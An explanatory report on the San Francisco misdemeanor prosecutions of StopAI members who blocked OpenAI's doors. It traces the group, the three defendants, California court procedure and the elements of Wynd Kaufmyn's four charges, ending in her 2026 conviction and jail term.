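# The San Francisco prosecutions of StopAI protesters for blocking OpenAI's doors

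## The protesters, OpenAI and how a misdemeanor case runs in California

Between October 2024 and February 2025, members of the protest group StopAI blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and StopAI wants the government to shut the company down. The District Attorney, the city's elected prosecutor, charged three of the protesters with misdemeanors, which are less serious than felonies and are punished in California with a fine or time in a county jail. By the summer of 2026, only one of the three, a retired college teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, had stood trial. A jury convicted her that June, and she went to jail in August.

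The public record of the case is limited. The fullest official account is a June 9 press release from the San Francisco District Attorney, *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), which gives the prosecution's version in a few paragraphs. Most other information comes from local reporters, chiefly at the public broadcaster KQED and the news site Gazetteer SF, and from the defendants and their lawyers. The defendants were openly promoting a cause.

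### StopAI and why it chose OpenAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag on social media (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as a person at most mental work). Both men had been involved in Pause AI, a movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, but Pause AI forbids its members to break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organization, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had kicked them out.

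The group is small. KQED described it as mostly people who once lived together in a house in West Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of the group, cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. About 20 members came to the press conference at the start of Kaufmyn's trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the group's emailed press release.

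StopAI's main demand, as Morgan (2026) summarized it in a profile of the movement, is a permanent and binding international ban on developing both AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the February 2025 protest, the group also called for OpenAI to close, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. StopAI has since deleted an earlier, more detailed proposal that, by Weiss-Blatt's account, would have banned neural networks above a computing limit of 10^25 operations and punished violations with life in prison. Dozens of existing models had already passed that limit.

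OpenAI was an obvious target for people who hold these views because it openly says it is trying to build AGI, which it defines as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." The company says it is developing the technology for the benefit of all humanity. Kirchner argued to KQED in February 2025 that nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever, and that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. He concluded that a company that cannot offer such a proof should not exist.

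StopAI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%. On the day her trial opened, Kaufmyn quoted a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us." Altman also signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. StopAI's members go further than the people they quote, because they think extinction is the likely result of building such systems. In November 2025, Kaufmyn told reporters that there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years."

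It is less clear how a sit-in was supposed to help. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post of October 14, 2024, an organizer announced a peaceful blockade of the company's gate for the following week. The post includes the claim that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centers. The organizer's own view was more modest. He or she saw a blockade as a practical way to make trouble for OpenAI and draw public attention, and thought that stopping AI would take many other communities acting together. The difference matters legally because it is easier to argue that a blockade was needed to prevent a disaster if the blockade itself could have prevented it.

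StopAI modeled itself on the British climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and it has always called itself nonviolent. Two events strained that reputation while the case awaited trial. In November 2025 the group announced that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house. StopAI said publicly that he had never been a member, though months earlier he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and been told that it would. Neither event was part of the charges against the protesters.

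The group's message has also softened. Kaufmyn told Morgan that StopAI now talks more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, because "we don't want the message to be all doom." After her sentencing, she told Gazetteer SF that the organizers were shifting their focus from AI executives to the legislators in City Hall (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*).

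### The three defendants

Sam Kirchner, 27, is a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student who moved from Seattle to start StopAI. He disappeared on November 21, 2025, the day of a court hearing in the case, and nobody in the group had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened.

Guido Reichstadter, a jeweler in his mid-forties with a degree in physics and mathematics, left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. He had earlier spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the end of the constitutional right to abortion. He and StopAI parted in 2025. Morgan reports that he left in August amid internal disputes, while the group said publicly that it had removed him. He still appeared beside Kaufmyn on the morning her trial began.

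Wynd Kaufmyn was 68 when the jury convicted her. She had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, in computer science according to KQED and in engineering according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She met the other two at a protest in support of Palestine, started going to StopAI meetings and is now on its leadership council.

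Techdirt lists a fourth defendant, Derek Allen, whom KQED's account of the case leaves out.

KQED reported in December 2025 that all three defendants readily admitted they had stopped business at OpenAI. They were going to court to publicize their cause and had little interest in proving their innocence. That is unusual for criminal defendants, and it made some stages of the case matter far more than others.

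### The stages of a misdemeanor case

A case starts with the police. An officer who sees a misdemeanor can arrest the person, but California law generally favors a citation, a written notice to appear in court on a given date, which the person signs before going free. Officers can still take someone to jail in certain situations, for example if they think the offense would continue. According to the District Attorney, officers at the February 2025 blockade first told the protesters that they could continue from the public sidewalk a few feet away, then cited those who did not move.

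A person who has been cited is charged only if the District Attorney files a case, normally within a year of the offense. The District Attorney also chooses which offenses to charge and can offer a plea bargain. In a felony case, the prosecutor usually has to show a judge at a preliminary hearing that there is enough evidence to proceed. Misdemeanor cases have no such hearing, so the prosecutor's choice of charges largely determines what the trial will be about.

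The defendant then comes before a judge for arraignment, hears the charges and enters a plea. A defendant who cannot afford a lawyer gets a public defender. The judge also sets the terms of release, which can include bail or a stay-away order barring the defendant from a particular place while the case is pending. Breaking the order can lead to a new arrest. Reichstadter was arrested this way in December 2025 when he went back to OpenAI's headquarters. If a defendant misses a hearing, the judge can issue a bench warrant for their arrest, as a judge did when Kirchner failed to appear.

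State law entitles a defendant to a trial within 45 days of arraignment, or 30 days if the defendant is in jail. Defendants often give up that right to give their lawyers time to prepare. More than 15 months passed between the February blockade and Kaufmyn's conviction.

Much of the argument in a protest case takes place before testimony begins. Each side asks the judge to rule on what evidence jurors may hear. Either side can also subpoena people, which legally requires them to testify or hand over documents. Someone who is subpoenaed can file a motion to quash, which asks the judge to cancel the subpoena. More than one judge may be involved. When Altman's lawyers tried to get the defense's subpoena of him canceled, Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial.

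The judge decides which defenses the jury can consider, as well as what evidence it hears. Jurors get the law from the judge's instructions, and in California the judge has to instruct them on a defense only if there is substantial evidence for it, meaning enough for a reasonable juror to accept every part of it. If one part has no support, the judge can keep the whole defense from the jury. The StopAI defendants wanted to rely on the necessity defense, which claims that breaking the law was justified to prevent a greater and imminent harm. They did not dispute blocking the doors, so the ruling on this defense was very important. Kaufmyn guessed that her trial would last about ten days if the judge allowed the defense, and less if not.

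At trial, twelve jurors decide the facts. The prosecutor has to prove every element of each charge beyond a reasonable doubt, and the jurors must all agree to convict or acquit. If they can't agree, the judge declares a mistrial and the District Attorney decides whether to retry the case. An acquittal is final, but the judge can still dismiss a count after a conviction. Kaufmyn's lawyer said the judge did this with one of her four counts.

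The judge alone chooses the sentence, within limits the legislature sets, and can combine jail, a fine, community service and a new stay-away order. People often spend less time in jail than their sentence because California gives conduct credit, which takes days off for good behavior.

A person convicted of a misdemeanor has 30 days from the judgment to file a notice of appeal. The appeal goes to the appellate division of the superior court, a panel of judges within the same court that held the trial. The panel looks for legal mistakes that could have affected the result and does not rehear witnesses or reweigh the evidence. A defendant can ask it to review, for example, a judge's refusal to let jurors consider a defense.

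### Timeline

The sources disagree about when the trial took place. Techdirt gives January 6, 2025, as the trial date for Kirchner and Reichstadter, and October 20, 2025, as the start of a jury trial of four defendants. Both dates conflict with KQED's report that the three defendants were still awaiting trial in December 2025, and with Gazetteer SF's description of Kaufmyn as the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. They were probably dates for other court proceedings, and the table treats them that way.

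| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 21, 2024 | StopAI members block the entrance to OpenAI's offices | Techdirt |
| January 6, 2025 | Court date for Kirchner and Reichstadter over blockades in 2024 | Techdirt |
| February 22, 2025 | Protesters chain the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sit in front of them | San Francisco District Attorney |
| October 20, 2025 | Court date for Kirchner, Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Allen | Techdirt |
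| November 3, 2025 | The defense serves Altman with a subpoena on a theater stage | Techdirt |
| November 21, 2025 | Judge Evangelista leaves the subpoena to the trial judge and issues a bench warrant for Kirchner | KQED |
| December 4, 2025 | Police arrest Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters | KQED |
| December 5, 2025 | The trial, due to start that day, has moved to January 29, 2026 | KQED |
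| December 2025 | A judge quashes the Altman subpoena | Gazetteer SF |
| By early June 2026 (exact date not reported) | Kaufmyn's trial opens | Gazetteer SF |
| June 9, 2026 | The District Attorney announces Kaufmyn's conviction | San Francisco District Attorney |
| June 22, 2026 (scheduled date) | Sentencing of Kaufmyn, who receives 14 days in jail | San Francisco District Attorney for the date, Gazetteer SF for the sentence |
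| August 14, 2026 | Date set for Kaufmyn to begin her jail term | Gazetteer SF |
| August 2026 | Kaufmyn gives an interview from San Francisco County Jail | Democracy Now! |

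## The arrests and what became of each defendant

StopAI wanted the police to arrest its members. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the organizer set out the plan for October 2024 and after. Members would block the company's gate, go to jail, and repeat this after each release until a judge held them in custody to await trial. They would then argue the necessity defense. The organizer thought that if they won, they might be free to block AI companies' doors as often as they liked. The plan depended on their being prosecuted. The police and the District Attorney could have frustrated it by clearing the doorway each time and sending everyone home, which seems to be roughly what the police did at first.

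### The blockades of 2024

StopAI began blocking OpenAI's doors in September, although Reichstadter told KQED that the group had done so "from October to February." The first three rows below come from StopAI's event page for a court date in January 2025, which lists three blockades in 2024. The last row comes from the District Attorney and from reporters.

| Date | Place | What the protesters blocked | Arrests | Charges |
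| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday, September 12, 2024 | 1515 3rd Street | The road in front of OpenAI | Number unknown | Yes, against Kirchner and Reichstadter |
| Tuesday, September 24, 2024 | 575 Florida Street | The entrance | Number unknown | Yes, against Kirchner and Reichstadter |
| Monday, October 21, 2024 | 575 Florida Street | The entrance | Number unknown | Yes, against Kirchner and Reichstadter |
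| Saturday, February 22, 2025 | 1455 3rd Street | The front doors, with a chain and padlock | Three | Yes, against Kaufmyn and Reichstadter; unclear for others |

The page is an invitation to supporters, not a court record, but the group had little reason to misstate the dates of the protests for which its members were going on trial. Neither the page nor KQED's later summary of the 2024 protests gives the number of arrests.

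It is also uncertain whether anyone spent time in jail that autumn. The best evidence is the organizer's reply to a reader on October 15, 2024, after the two September blockades. The reader, who had once clerked for an appeals court, had predicted "catch and release," meaning the police would remove the protesters and let them go, since that is usually easier than taking a peaceful trespasser to trial. The organizer said this was already happening, but expected it to end as the blockades continued and more people joined.

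Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to stand trial for all three of the 2024 actions on January 6, 2025, eleven weeks after the October 21 blockade, at the courthouse at 850 Bryant Street. StopAI expected the judge to postpone the trial until late January. The group's posts and KQED's reporting don't give the date the District Attorney filed the charges or the outcome of the January 6 hearing. The charges were evidently still pending afterward, because KQED described StopAI members as already facing charges from 2024 when they returned to OpenAI in February.

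The Florida Street blockades may have been harder to prosecute as trespassing. The organizer believed the gate there opened directly onto the public sidewalk, so the people sitting in front of it would not have been on private property, but was not certain and deferred to Kirchner. The former law clerk also warned that OpenAI could sue the protesters for damages. The organizer had not thought of that, and wondered whether a lawsuit would be a serious risk or a good chance to air accusations against the company. Neither KQED nor Gazetteer SF mentions such a suit in its coverage of the case.

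### Saturday, February 22, 2025

Four days after the January court date, StopAI invited supporters to a lawful protest at OpenAI's offices, at 1455 3rd Street in Mission Bay. The group said nobody planned to block a road or an entrance and that they would only hold signs.

StopAI's invitation for February 22 also advertised a "legal protest" at that address, from 2 to 4 p.m. The protest was about the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute, and the invitation described it as a killing. Most of the people who came protested legally. FOX LA reported that the group had announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors.

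KQED's Brian Krans and a reporter for Golden Gate Xpress, San Francisco State University's student newspaper, were both there and wrote the most detailed press accounts of the afternoon. About 35 people took part, according to the Xpress article *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*.

Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn, "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company." He invited everyone who agreed to join what he called an act of civil disobedience, and said the aim was to try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. Reichstadter then called OpenAI an illegitimate business and claimed a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to people's lives. KQED reported that he then put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. The protesters chanted that when whistleblowers die, resistance is justified, and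 five of them stayed at the entrance.

Reichstadter was using the language of the defense he meant to raise in court before he had done anything that required one. StopAI had told its supporters in January that it would plead necessity. A speech made on the spot, in front of a reporter, is useful evidence that a defendant sincerely believed there was an emergency. It is just as useful to a prosecutor, because both men had said publicly that they were closing the doors on purpose and wanted to stop the company's work, so nobody could later claim the blockade was a misunderstanding.

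The following account comes mainly from a San Francisco District Attorney press release summarizing testimony and evidence from Kaufmyn's trial. OpenAI called 911 to have the protesters removed. Officers told the people at the door that they were on private property and could continue the protest if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters, including Kaufmyn, refused. The officers cited them and cut the chain off the door.

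The District Attorney's press release is the winning side's account, and neither reporter mentions the 911 call or the offer of the sidewalk. If the release summarizes the testimony fairly, both details were given under oath. They are also consistent with what the reporters saw. Golden Gate Xpress reported that officers warned the protesters about misdemeanor trespassing charges, then arrested them one by one. Captain Sean Perdomo said the penalty could be up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. After three arrests, officers cut the lock and chain with bolt cutters.

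The offer was very important to the later case because it let prosecutors present the arrests as a dispute over a few feet of pavement, in which the police had protected the right to protest and the protesters had turned down the offer. Accepting would have defeated StopAI's purpose, since people on the sidewalk would not have been blocking the doors and the police would have had no reason to arrest them.

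The sources differ on what happened to the three afterward, but they can both be true. The student reporter watched officers walk Derek Allen to a police wagon as he called on others to follow his example, while the District Attorney mentions only citations. California police can arrest someone, drive them away and release them with a citation the same day. No account of that afternoon records how long the protesters spent in custody.

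No single source names all three people arrested. KQED identified Reichstadter and Kaufmyn among those detained, and the student newspaper identified Allen. If the count of three is right, they were the three, and police did not arrest Kirchner that day, even though he had announced the blockade through a bullhorn. He may still have faced charges over it, because a prosecutor can charge someone who wasn't arrested. His known charges date from 2024.

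According to KQED's account, Krans saw Reichstadter attach the chain. The headline of the District Attorney's release describes a woman convicted "after chaining doors," but the text attributes the chain to "the protesters" as a group and describes Kaufmyn as sitting down in front of the door. Levy (2025), reporting for the public radio station KALW, wrote that three members had chained themselves to the doors, which does not match either account. The chain held the doors shut, and the protesters sat in front of it without being chained themselves.

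OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday in February, so there was much less work to disrupt. Levy described the aim as stopping employees from going to work, which would fit the 2024 blockades, since they all took place on weekdays. The closure complicated the case for both sides. Prosecutors had to prove interference with business on a day when the office was shut, and the defense had to argue that sitting outside it was a necessary response to an emergency.

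### The trial date moves

Kaufmyn's court number, 25404422, appears to belong to a case that the District Attorney filed in 2025, separate from the one over the 2024 blockades. By autumn 2025, the court was preparing to try several people together. Techdirt lists four defendants for October 20: Kirchner, Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Allen. StopAI's press invitation for the next date, November 21, named only the first three. Allen had since dropped out of the joint trial, if he was ever formally part of it. A dismissal, a plea bargain or a postponement could explain his absence, but neither StopAI nor KQED gave a reason.

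The trial was due to start on November 21. On the courthouse steps, Reichstadter told activists and reporters that he was willing to do whatever it took, nonviolently, because his children's future was at stake. Levy reported that the judge postponed the trial that day to December 5. By December 5, the court had moved it again, to January 29, 2026.

The reasons for these delays are not known, but there are several possible ones. In November, a defendant had failed to appear and Altman's lawyers were fighting his subpoena. In December, another defendant was in jail. January 29 then passed without a trial, and neither KQED nor Gazetteer SF has explained what happened that day or in the next four months.

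The delays probably hurt StopAI more than they hurt the prosecution. The main witnesses to the blockade were police officers, several people had recorded or written down what happened, and the protesters admitted most of it. But StopAI was counting on public attention. It had a press conference, three willing defendants and a celebrity witness ready for November, and would have only one of those defendants by the time a jury sat.

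### Kirchner's missed hearing

Kirchner did not come to court on November 21, and Judge Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. By then he had broken with StopAI after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, one of its leaders. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place because callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people," as Goldman reported. Members of StopAI said they knew of no specific threat.

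Kirchner's disappearance left the case without one of its defendants. He had co-founded StopAI, faced charges going back to its earliest blockades, and was one of the two men who had explained the February blockade to the crowd. StopAI's members said that the court had voided the subpoena for Altman because Kirchner missed the hearing at which the judge was to discuss it, according to Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, which summarizes a report by the news site SFGATE. KQED's account of the hearing doesn't support that explanation, since the judge left the subpoena undecided that day.

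Hall, the man Kirchner had allegedly hit, spent two and a half weeks looking for him in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area. He worried that Kirchner might become violent or come to harm. Morgan reported that Kirchner's bicycle and camping gear were gone from his house. On the morning Kaufmyn's trial opened, Gazetteer SF asked her about Kirchner, and she turned to the camera streaming the event and asked him to get in touch.

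Kirchner's disappearance does not end the criminal case against him. A bench warrant normally stays in force until the police find the defendant, the defendant comes to court, or a judge withdraws it. The deadline for filing misdemeanor charges no longer matters because prosecutors met it. If Kirchner reappears, he could face the original charges and possibly a new one for failing to appear. California judges can sometimes try misdemeanor defendants in their absence, but there is no sign that the San Francisco court considered doing so.

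### Reichstadter's return to OpenAI

After Reichstadter was arrested with other StopAI members, a judge barred him from OpenAI's premises, but he would not stay away. KQED did not report the date of the order or its exact terms. In September 2025 he went on a 30-day hunger strike outside another AI company, Anthropic. As KQED described the order, it did not cover that address.

On Wednesday, December 3, two days before the trial was due to start, he announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. Police arrested him outside its headquarters the next day. Jail records showed that he entered San Francisco County Jail that evening and was still being held without bail on Friday.

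Reichstadter was jailed with no immediate way out for coming back to protest, whereas in February, by the District Attorney's account, he had received only a citation for chaining the doors shut and refusing to leave. The second arrest involved a judge's direct order. Courts have good reason to treat disobedience of an order more severely than the minor offense behind it, because if a defendant can ignore the conditions of release, the court has little left to use except custody. The October 2024 post had predicted this outcome. Its plan was for protesters to keep returning to the gate until the courts held them before trial, and Reichstadter, who had left the group by then, was the one who carried it that far.

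It is unclear how long he stayed in jail. He was probably out by February 2026, when Morgan described him as acting independently and recruiting people to the cause. He was certainly out by the morning Kaufmyn's trial began, when he stood next to her at City Hall. Reporters also did not say whether prosecutors added a charge for violating the order.

### How Kaufmyn came to stand trial alone

In late February 2026, the District Attorney apparently still intended to try two people, as Morgan wrote that Reichstadter was awaiting trial with one other StopAI member. That member was presumably Kaufmyn, since Kirchner was missing. About three months later, only Kaufmyn went before a jury.

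Under California law, people charged together are tried together unless a judge orders separate trials. So either a judge separated Reichstadter's case from Kaufmyn's in the spring of 2026, or his case ended before hers began, or prosecutors had never formally joined the two cases and the court had only been scheduling them for the same day. Neither the District Attorney's release nor Gazetteer SF's report from the opening of the trial mentions an order separating them, and the release does not mention any co-defendants.

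Kaufmyn and Reichstadter may have been tried separately because they faced different accusations. StopAI's page for the January 2025 court date names Kirchner and Reichstadter but not Kaufmyn, which suggests that she had no charges from 2024. According to the District Attorney's summary, the evidence at her trial concerned only February 22. Reichstadter also faced charges over the earlier blockades, and perhaps over the alleged violation of the stay-away order. A jury that heard about all of that might have held it against Kaufmyn, and separate trials are meant to prevent that kind of unfairness. This is an inference from the dates, and the lawyers may have had other reasons.

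It is also unclear what became of the 2024 charges. In November 2025 StopAI was still saying publicly that the trial would cover repeated blockades, but Morgan, writing three months later, mentioned only the February 2025 protests. Prosecutors may have dropped the older charges to present a simpler case about one afternoon, for which they had a chain, a 911 call and a refusal to move. It is equally possible that they left the older charges pending against the two founders.

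The largest gap in the record is the status of Reichstadter's case. No jury had decided it by June 2026, since Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in the city. He could have accepted a plea bargain, prosecutors could have dropped the charges, or a judge could have placed him in a diversion program, which ends in dismissal if the defendant meets certain conditions. He may also still be waiting for trial. When Democracy Now! interviewed Kaufmyn that August, it introduced her as believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting the development of AI. Reichstadter had been in jail eight months earlier, so the description is accurate only if it means serving a sentence after a conviction.

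On a Thursday, the court ordered Kaufmyn to appear the following week, around the start of June. She blamed the short notice for the poor turnout at the press conference. She was free during at least the last months of her case and stayed out of custody after the verdict. Of the four defendants Techdirt had listed the previous October, she was the only one who got the jury trial StopAI had been asking for.

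## The four charges and what prosecutors had to prove

Kaufmyn stood trial on four misdemeanor counts, all for the afternoon of Saturday, February 22, 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney lists the charges under the California Penal Code as interfering with a business (602.1(a)), trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (602(k)), unlawful assembly (407) and refusing to disperse (409). OpenAI's offices were closed that day, which matters most for the two charges about interfering with a business.

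Neither the District Attorney's release nor the press coverage includes the instructions the judge read to the jury. California judges normally start from the standard instructions of the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts. The table lists the elements of each offense, meaning the separate facts a prosecutor must prove. The elements for section 602.1 come from the statute, and those for the other offenses come from the standard instructions.

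| Offense | What the prosecutor had to prove | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interfering with a business, 602.1(a) | The defendant intentionally interfered with a lawful business at an establishment open to the public, by obstructing or intimidating customers or people trying to carry on business, and refused to leave when the owner, the owner's agent or an officer acting at their request asked | 90 days in jail, a $400 fine, or both |
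| Trespass with intent to interfere, 602(k) | The defendant willfully entered someone else's land or building, intended on entering to interfere with a lawful business there, and actually did interfere with it | Six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |
| Unlawful assembly, 407 | The defendant willfully took part in a gathering of two or more people who had assembled to commit a crime, or to do something lawful in a violent manner, and knew that the gathering was unlawful | Six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |
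| Refusing to disperse, 409 | The defendant was at the scene of a riot, an attempted riot or an unlawful assembly, a public officer lawfully ordered the defendant to disperse, and the defendant willfully stayed | Six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |

Only section 602.1 sets its own maximum penalty. The limit for the other offenses comes from section 19 of the Penal Code, the general rule for misdemeanors, and matches the figures the police captain gave at the scene. Shouse Law Group, a criminal defense firm, lists section 19 among its references for unlawful assembly.

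Gazetteer SF reported before the trial that Kaufmyn could face up to a year in jail, which is more than any single count carries. A judge can order sentences on separate counts to be served one after another. But section 654 of the code generally stops a judge from punishing a person twice for the same act, and all four of Kaufmyn's counts came from sitting in front of one door. The additional counts therefore raised her possible sentence less than they would have if each had come from a separate act.

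### Interfering with a business

Parts of this charge were easy to prove. Section 602.1 of the California Penal Code covers a person who refuses to leave after the owner, or an officer acting for the owner, asks them to. If the District Attorney's account is accurate, OpenAI's 911 call and the protesters' refusal to move met that requirement. There was also little doubt that the obstruction was intentional, since Kirchner had announced it through a bullhorn. The prosecutor, Michael Foley, did not need to show that Kaufmyn had touched the chain, because sitting in front of a door also obstructs it.

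It was harder to show that OpenAI's headquarters was a "business establishment open to the public." Section 602.1 doesn't define the phrase, but its reference to customers suggests places anyone can walk into, such as shops, banks and restaurants. OpenAI's customers use its products online, and the District Attorney describes the building as "corporate offices." Foley could have pointed to a reception desk, deliveries or invited visitors. The defense could have answered that having a front door doesn't make a private office open to the public, and that this one was closed even to its own staff that day. No published account explains how Foley handled the point.

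The Saturday closure raised a second difficulty under the same section. A defendant has to interfere by obstructing or intimidating customers or "those attempting to carry on business." OpenAI called 911, so someone acting for the company evidently knew about the protest, and a guard or weekend employee might count. But neither KQED nor the District Attorney mentions anyone who tried to get in and failed. Without such a person, Foley would have had to argue that a chained door obstructs anyone who might have wanted to use it, which is a loose reading of "attempting."

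Section 602.1 also exempts people engaged in lawful union activity and anyone on the premises "engaging in activities protected by" the state or federal constitution. To apply the second exemption, a judge must first decide what the constitutions protect. StopAI's speeches, signs and chants about AI were political speech, which has the strongest protection, but the chain and the sit-in do not have the same protection.

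*In re Brown* (1973), a California Supreme Court ruling on an earlier San Francisco protest, helps separate protected speech from punishable conduct. The court held that the state could not punish people merely for loud shouting that disturbed others, but could punish shouting that was only a guise for disrupting lawful activity. It also quoted an older federal ruling that conduct does not become lawful because people carry it out partly in words. Under that reasoning, the constitutions protected what StopAI said at OpenAI's door but probably did not protect keeping the door shut. The police offered the protesters the sidewalk, where they could have gone on speaking a few feet away, and this supports that reading.

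The defense had a better argument based on where the protest took place. California's constitution protects speech more broadly than the federal one does. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects some speech and petitioning in privately owned shopping centers, and later decisions have made that protection depend on whether the property is freely open to the public. The offense required Foley to show that OpenAI's entrance was open to the public, but showing this also strengthened the protesters' claim to a constitutional right to speak there. Even so, a right to speak outside a building would not include a right to lock it. The judge eventually dismissed this count, for what Kaufmyn's lawyer described to Gazetteer SF as First Amendment reasons.

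### Trespassing with intent to interfere

Section 602(k) applies to any land or building that belongs to someone else, as set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2930. Trespass* (2025). Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that the headquarters was closed to the public or that the protesters got inside. If the strip between the sidewalk and the doors was private, as the officers told them, the protesters entered OpenAI's land by walking onto it.

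The trespass law then numbered 602(j) can apply to buildings open to the public, the California Superior Court Appellate Department held in *People v. Brown* (1965). In June 1964, demonstrators protesting Bank of America's hiring practices spent about two hours changing and counting coins at the counters of one of its branches. They later argued that the law was meant for open country and could not apply to a city building that the public was welcome to enter. The judges disagreed. They read "any lands" to include buildings and held that an invitation to the public makes no difference, because the crime lies in entering with an improper purpose.

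Foley therefore had to prove purpose at the time of entry. Kaufmyn could have argued that she walked up to the building to demonstrate and only later decided to sit down in front of the doors, since StopAI had advertised a "legal protest." But the group had also said beforehand that some members would risk arrest, and its founders explained the blockade to the crowd before it began. Jurors can infer intent from conduct. One of the bank protesters testified that he wanted the bank to lose business, and the other two denied any wish to interfere, but the appellate judges found ample evidence against all three.

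Foley also had to prove actual interference, and the closed office was the defense's best fact on this point. At the bank, tellers had to serve customers by reaching over and around the demonstrators. Nothing comparable appears in the accounts of February 22, and nobody reported that an employee went home or that OpenAI canceled a meeting. But the front doors were unusable until the police cut the chain, and someone at OpenAI had to deal with the protest. Foley could have argued that running a business includes controlling its building, even when most of the staff are away. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on this count too, so the jurors must have found some interference, but it is not clear what they thought it was.

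The standard instruction also allows a conviction for damaging someone's property rights, without proof of an effect on business. An owner's right to use its own front door might have qualified. The District Attorney described the count only as interfering with a business, which suggests that Foley did not rely on this alternative.

In the bank case, the appellate judges also upheld the trial judge's refusal to let the defendants present evidence that they believed the bank discriminated in hiring. A sincere political motive does not disprove an intent to interfere, and may help to prove it. Kaufmyn's beliefs about AI could help her only if the judge allowed a separate defense that made them relevant.

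### Whether a peaceful sit-in can be an unlawful assembly

Everyone who described the February blockade described it as nonviolent, so the charge of unlawful assembly looks odd at first. The California Penal Code defines the term in section 407. It covers two or more people who assemble "to do an unlawful act," and also people who do a lawful act in a "violent, boisterous, or tumultuous manner." (The section contains only the definition. Section 408 makes it a crime to take part, so the District Attorney's citation of 407 is probably shorthand.)

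*In re Brown* is the leading decision on this offense. On January 23, 1969, about 1,000 people gathered at San Francisco State College during a student strike, although the college had banned rallies in the center of the campus. The crowd was loud but generally orderly. A college official and then a police lieutenant declared the assembly unlawful and told people to leave. Within minutes, officers surrounded those who remained and arrested more than 400 of them. Juries convicted 12 demonstrators of taking part in an unlawful assembly and disturbing the peace.

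The Supreme Court of California threw out all the convictions. It held that when people gather to do something lawful, the assembly is a crime only if it is violent or poses a clear and present danger of imminent violence. A crowd that is only noisy, or that frightens people because its ideas are unpopular, does not meet that test. The justices quoted a 1927 opinion that gave college football games as an example of boisterous and tumultuous gatherings that are not considered unlawful assemblies.

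This requirement of violence does not extend to people who gather to do an "unlawful act," which the justices read to mean a crime under state law. The 12 demonstrators escaped conviction under that part of the definition because in January 1969 it covered only people who assembled to do such an act and then separated "without doing or advancing toward it." The only evidence that they had planned a crime was what they did at the rally, and the same conduct could not show both that they had such a plan and that they had taken no step toward carrying it out. The legislature deleted the "without doing or advancing" wording later in 1969, so Kaufmyn could not make this argument.

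The standard instruction reflects this history. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2685. Participating in an Unlawful Assembly* (2024) requires violence only when a group gathers for a lawful purpose. A group that assembles "to commit a crime" is unlawful even if its members behave calmly. Because trespass is a crime, a peaceful sit-in on private property can be an unlawful assembly.

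Because the StopAI protesters were sitting on the ground, Foley could not rely on the violent half of the definition and needed an underlying crime. The violent half would have fit conduct like that in the California Court of Appeal's *In re Wagner* (1981), where demonstrators threw rocks, unopened soda cans and steel pipes at the windows of a community center that was displaying a Ku Klux Klan symbol. The assembly charge against StopAI therefore depended on the trespass charges, but not completely. It concerned the group's purpose in assembling, so jurors could find that the group set out to trespass even if they doubted that it managed to disrupt a closed office.

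The defense could still argue that the assembly as a whole had a lawful purpose, since about 35 people attended, most of them to hold signs. Foley could reply that two people are enough for an unlawful assembly, and five stayed at the entrance. He also had to prove that Kaufmyn knew the assembly was unlawful. Kirchner had called the blockade civil disobedience, which normally implies breaking the law, and according to Golden Gate Xpress, the police warned the protesters about trespassing charges before arresting them. But Reichstadter had told the crowd that they had a legal right to act, and someone who believed him might not have known the assembly was unlawful, at least until the police warned them.

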